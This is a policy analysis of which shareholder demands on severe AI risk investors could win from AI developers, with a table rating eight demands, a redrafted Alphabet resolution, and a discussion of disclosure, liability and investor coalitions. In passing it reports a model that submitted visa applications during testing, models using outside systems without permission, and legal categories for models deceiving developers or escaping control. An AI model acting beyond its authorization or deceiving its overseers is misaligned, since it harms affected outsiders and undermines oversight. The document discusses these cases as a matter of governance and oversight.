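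Investors are much less likely to have influenced company conduct on severe risks than on other risks. SB 53 built on safety frameworks that developers had already written, and evaluators argued for embedded access. Investors are very unlikely to have supplied the language for these changes, because they hadn't asked about biological weapons or loss of control in the AI resolutions they had filed.

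## Which demands could be won, and from which companies

Values-driven investors have barely asked AI companies about severe risks, so there is no record of how often such requests succeed. The best guide is the outcome of similar requests elsewhere. Companies usually agree to requests that are easy to meet, and they make harder changes mainly when directors fear losing their seats or someone with legal power is also pressing them.

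The table rates eight demands by the chance that a serious campaign, backed by several large funds, would get a company to agree by the end of 2028 to do more than the law requires. The ratings are judgments rather than calculations. "Likely" means better than even odds, "possible" means between one in five and even, and "unlikely" means less than one in five.

| Demand | Founder-controlled (Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX) | One vote per share (Microsoft, Amazon) | Public benefit corporation (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
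| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly report on keeping to the safety framework | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Board committee charter that names severe AI risk | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Publication of outside evaluators' findings | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Public reports of serious incidents | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Possible | Likely | Likely |
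| Executive pay tied to safety | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Fixed share of computing power for safety research | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Binding commitment to halt training or release | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Founder-controlled companies differ a lot. Alphabet already publishes safety information about its models, while SpaceX has put up barriers to shareholder proposals and lawsuits, so winning a demand there is barely possible.

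### Reports and board duties

A yearly report on the safety framework would list each promise in it and whether the company kept it. Much of the material already exists. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, any role outside evaluators had, and the steps they took under the framework. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Writing the report might take a few people a month or two, which would be easier for a company than admitting a broken promise.

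Investors could ask for a report on each of a company's safety promises. It would have to include what the company hadn't done, which reports on individual models mostly leave out. Outsiders could check the report's dates against launch announcements and evaluators' reports, but they couldn't verify tests the company kept internal. Microsoft and Amazon would probably agree to such a report, since investors have won comparable ones on political spending and opioid risks. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse, given their stated public purposes.

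Amending a board committee's charter requires even less of a company, only one paragraph and a few hours of directors' time each year. Anyone can read the charter, but outsiders can't tell how long the committee discussed a dangerous model. The White House accord already contains a similar provision. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. But the companies promised only to "aim" to hold a committee meeting by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

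Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six companies that signed the accord, so investors could ask both to match it. That request would be hard to call extreme, since Meta and SpaceX have accepted it. Microsoft already gives a board committee responsibility for AI, so it would only need to name severe risks among that committee's duties. Alphabet removed human rights from its audit committee's duties after five years, so investors probably shouldn't concede much in return for a charter amendment alone.

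### Evaluators and incidents

A company that agreed to publish outside evaluators' findings would have to give a named organization access to each frontier model and let it report its conclusions, with only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker removed. The company would use staff time, risk leaks, and occasionally get a bad review just before a launch. Compliance is fairly easy to verify because the evaluator can say publicly if the company blocked its report.

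SB 53 could have required much of this. It was originally meant to require independent audits from 2030, but an analysis by the California Legislature lists that requirement among the provisions dropped. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a newer California law that creates a voluntary system of approved auditors. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to want one. The deadlines in the White House accord don't specify when a company's auditor must finish or guarantee that outsiders will see the results.

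Anthropic and OpenAI already let evaluators publish their findings with redactions. Investors in those companies could probably win narrower redactions and the same access for every model. Microsoft has commissioned an outside review for religious investors, and Canadian banks have agreed to racial equity audits. But a bad evaluation could delay a product, unlike those reviews, so "possible" seems the right rating for Microsoft and Amazon.

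Whether incident reports are useful depends on what counts as an incident. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the categories under SB 53 include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Legislature exempted developers' incident reports from the public records law, so outsiders can't use that law to see them.

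Some alarming events probably fall outside this definition. In October 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported a State Department spokesman's account of an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing. The applications don't seem to have hurt anyone. But according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force, which told companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

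Investors could ask for a public list of every case in which a model used an outside system without permission, including when it happened, when the company noticed, and when the company told the victim. Victims could contradict a false entry. The main risks for the company would be lawsuits and angry customers, and a company that searches hard for incidents would look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed such incidents voluntarily, so publishing a regular list wouldn't be a huge step. Meta's disclosure is also the best reason to think a founder-controlled company might agree.

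### Staff and pay

SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable managers. Late changes weakened these protections, including the removal of contractors, according to the California Assembly's analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that the law now protects too few people.

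Investors could therefore ask a developer to give contractors the same protection and to publish the confidentiality terms it uses with staff and contractors. The developer would lose almost nothing by agreeing unless someone had something to report. Former workers could confirm whether the published terms were the real ones.

Whistleblower protection also has good precedents. In 2022, about half of the votes at Apple supported a request from Nia Impact Capital, an ethical investment firm, for a report on contract clauses that could stop workers from discussing harassment or discrimination. Apple later said it wouldn't use the clauses that way. In 2024, OpenAI stopped threatening to take equity from former employees who criticized the company, though after press reports and not because of shareholders. Whistleblower protection may be the most worth pursuing of the eight demands, because workers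 who can speak freely make every other promise easier to check.

Tying executive pay to safety is a less promising demand than it looks. In 2024, after Chinese hackers got into US officials' email, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' bonuses to security. It could do the same for severe AI risks, and shareholders could read the formula in the proxy statement. ICCR's members have also asked companies to consider child safety when they set executives' pay. No US law requires companies to tie pay to security, AI risks or child safety.

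It is hard to choose what a safety bonus should reward. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, still called 2010 its best year for safety and paid bonuses partly on that basis, because the bonus formula counted the number and potential severity of incidents across all its operations. An AI company that paid executives for having few incidents would give them a reason not to find any. Paying them for finishing tests before a release would be safer. A bonus also means little to founders like Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, who own vast amounts of stock and can refuse investors' request to tie pay to safety anyway.

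### Computing power and halts

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team broke up in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received that much. Outsiders couldn't have checked the amount, because they can't see what a data center is running. A company could also relabel ordinary product work as safety work, since making a model follow instructions serves both safety and sales.

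Reserving a fixed share of computing for safety research would also be very expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A tenth of that is $80 billion, nearly as much as the company raised in its public offering, though some of it would pay for safety research that Anthropic would do anyway. No US law requires a minimum share. Investors would do better to ask each developer to report the percentage it spends on safety and explain what it counts. Anthropic might accept that request.

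A binding commitment to halt needs a written threshold, someone other than the chief executive to decide when the model has crossed it, and a penalty for going ahead. Otherwise the company can reinterpret the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it loosened that promise in early 2026. Moses finds no California law that requires a model to meet a safety standard before release. That could change, because the governor asked state agencies in September for recommendations on "kill switches."

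By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement, the company will keep embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training for at least six weeks. This shows that it will sometimes choose to delay, which is much easier than accepting a delay that someone else can impose. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can already halt a release, but it was two attorneys general who obtained that power in writing, and the committee doesn't have to use it.

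No investor campaign described so far won anything comparable. The closest request was probably for banks to keep their climate targets, and two Canadian banks dropped theirs when circumstances changed. Investors might persuade a developer to promise a halt that takes effect only after its main rivals sign the same promise. That would be worth having, but it wouldn't stop anything until the rivals signed.

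### One resolution, rewritten

Religious investors and others filed a resolution on AI oversight at Alphabet for 2026 that shows how a reasonable request can produce very little. The resolution, given in full in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asks the board to update the audit committee's charter to cover "responsible development and deployment" of AI and related human rights risks. The committee would review Alphabet's AI policies and discuss with the full board "matters deemed by the Committee to be significant."

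Alphabet could have complied with the resolution by adding one sentence to the committee's charter. The committee could then have decided that nothing was significant, without telling shareholders. The resolution doesn't define responsible development, set a date or ask the company to publish anything except, in effect, the new charter. According to its supporting statement, Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and the cable company Comcast already give a board committee this duty. The comparison was meant to show that the request was normal, but it also shows that the request isn't specific to companies developing frontier AI.

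Alphabet also has plenty of documents it could point to instead. It publishes a safety framework, reports on individual models, and an annual account of its work on responsible AI. A better resolution would ask for facts that those documents can leave out:

> Shareholders request that Alphabet publish a report by March 31 of each year, starting in 2028, at reasonable cost and omitting trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. For each model covered by its Frontier Safety Framework that the company released or used internally in the previous calendar year, the report should state:
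>
> 1. the date employees first used the model for work other than testing it, the date the company finished each test the Framework calls for, and the date the public got access;
> 2. which outside organizations tested the model, on what dates, and whether they were free to publish their conclusions;
> 3. each time the company departed from the Framework, or that it did not; and
> 4. the date directors received the test results.

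Suppose Alphabet answered that employees started using a model on February 1 and that it finished testing the model for hacking ability on May 10. Shareholders would learn that employees had used the model for 98 days before that testing was finished. They wouldn't have learned this through SB 53, because developers send their assessments of risks from internal use to the state in confidence. If directors received the results a week after the release, shareholders would know that the board couldn't have used them to oversee the decision to release. An answer of "none" to the third question would also be useful, because a whistleblower or a later lawsuit could prove it false.

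This version asks about one subject and leaves the choice of tests to management, which should help if Alphabet tries to exclude it as ordinary business. But the original won less than 5% of the vote, so Alphabet could instead exclude this version by arguing that it covers much the same subject. A filer could weaken that argument by dropping the question about directors.

The better plan is probably to adapt the text for Microsoft, where it should reach the ballot in 2027 and could in principle win. The filer would have to name Microsoft's own framework and models, and could also ask about the models Microsoft sells for OpenAI and Anthropic.

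### Whether disclosure changes anything

Most of the winnable demands are for disclosure, so their value depends on whether disclosure changes conduct, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that US companies' annual reports roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013 while becoming more repetitive and less specific. New disclosure requirements, including one to describe risks, explained most of the extra length.

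Anthropic's prospectus continues the trend. Its risk section is 69,800 words long (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*), about the length of a novel. The listed risks include both human extinction and damage to Dario Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Warnings this broad protect the company from lawsuits, but investors can learn very little from them about what the company will do on a particular day.

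Chakravorti also complains that Anthropic's reports on its public benefit describe its efforts but not their results. He wants a separate "Public Risk Statement" on harm to people outside the company. He runs a register of such harms, so he has a stake in the idea, but his criticism is fair. Even SB 53 may produce little new information, because developers that already publish the required facts in their usual model reports comply automatically.

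Defenders of disclosure reply that a precise statement creates liability if it is false. In US securities cases, courts often dismiss claims based on phrases like "safety is our priority" because no reasonable investor would rely on them. That defense is harder to make for a date or a number. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, shareholders sued the mine's owner, Massey Energy, partly over accident rates it had published. The case settled for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

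SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties are much smaller. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A 1% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offer price would cost investors about $15 billion. Shareholders rarely recover more than a small part of such losses, but even 1% would be about $150 million, or 150 times the maximum fine for one violation. The threat of shareholder lawsuits is weaker at SpaceX because the company limits them.

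Liability has two serious weaknesses. Massey and Boeing paid only after people had died, and a payment to shareholders would do little to make up for an AI catastrophe. Fear of liability can also make companies say less. A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Anthropic has warned investors that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives that objection some support.

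Investors should ask the same few questions every year, so that a missing answer is obvious. An honest company can also answer questions about the past, such as when it finished a test, more safely than questions about what a future model might do, because nobody knows how likely its next model is to escape human control.

Disclosure is also useful only if someone who reads it can act on it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and lets the government check their claims. They think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. The visa applications are a small example of how this can work, because officials learned of the incident and demanded reports from every company. There is no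 similar example yet of investors using an AI company's safety disclosure to force it to change. Disclosure is therefore worth winning mainly because it helps regulators, journalists, employees and large shareholders do things that a religious order can't do by itself.

### Who should ask

Small religious shareholders are best at raising demands early. They can object to a practice before anyone can show that it loses money, and they are willing to lose a vote several years in a row. They also have experience drafting resolutions. But threatening to sell $25,000 of stock puts little pressure on a board.

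Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which manages about $2.3 trillion of the country's oil money, adds votes and credibility. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so other funds can see its position while they can still change their votes. In 2024 it backed the unions' request for Apple to report on its use of AI. At Meta's 2026 meeting it objected to director John Elkann's reelection and published its reasons, according to UAO Research (2026), a newsletter drafted with AI for large diversified investors.

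Elkann kept his seat, and UAO Research reports that every Meta director won at least 82% of the vote. The fund's defeat was less complete than it looks, because Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes. If he supported all the directors, one who won 82% overall got only about 54% of the other votes. A public objection from Norway can therefore embarrass a founder's directors even though it can't remove them. At Microsoft or Amazon, the same share of outside votes would leave a director close to losing.

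Norway also has a stronger incentive to engage with companies than an ordinary index fund manager. UAO Research cites an argument by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst that such managers engage too little because they pay for the work while their clients get nearly all the benefit. Suppose a manager holds 8% of a company for clients and raises the company's value by $1 billion. The clients gain $80 million, but at a yearly fee of 0.05% the manager earns only an extra $40,000 a year. Norway's fund invests for one owner, the Norwegian state, which keeps the whole gain on the fund's shares.

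Religious and ethical investors can't count on Norway's sovereign wealth fund to support them on moral grounds. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical divestments while a commission reviewed its rules, partly because the old rules might have forced it to sell its shares in some of the biggest technology companies. The fund also profits when those companies grow. It would be more likely to support a request for dates and test results than a limit on training.

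A coalition can combine these strengths. A religious order could draft the resolution and make the moral case, a New York public pension fund could lead the talks and sue if the company left the resolution out of its proxy statement, and Norway's fund could announce its vote. The pension fund should lead because New York's funds have already made directors fear for their seats. The members would first need to agree on one request. If the religious order asked for a halt, the pension fund for a report and Norway's fund for a new committee, the company could grant the easiest request and say it had listened to everyone.

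Large funds can also use their position as lenders. UAO Research cites an estimate that AI-linked companies were heading toward 14% of the main index of safer US corporate bonds in 2026. Bondholders can't vote, but companies that keep borrowing need buyers for each new bond. A group of funds could ask for the yearly safety report before buying the next one. As with new shares, threatening not to buy would work best when other buyers are scarce.
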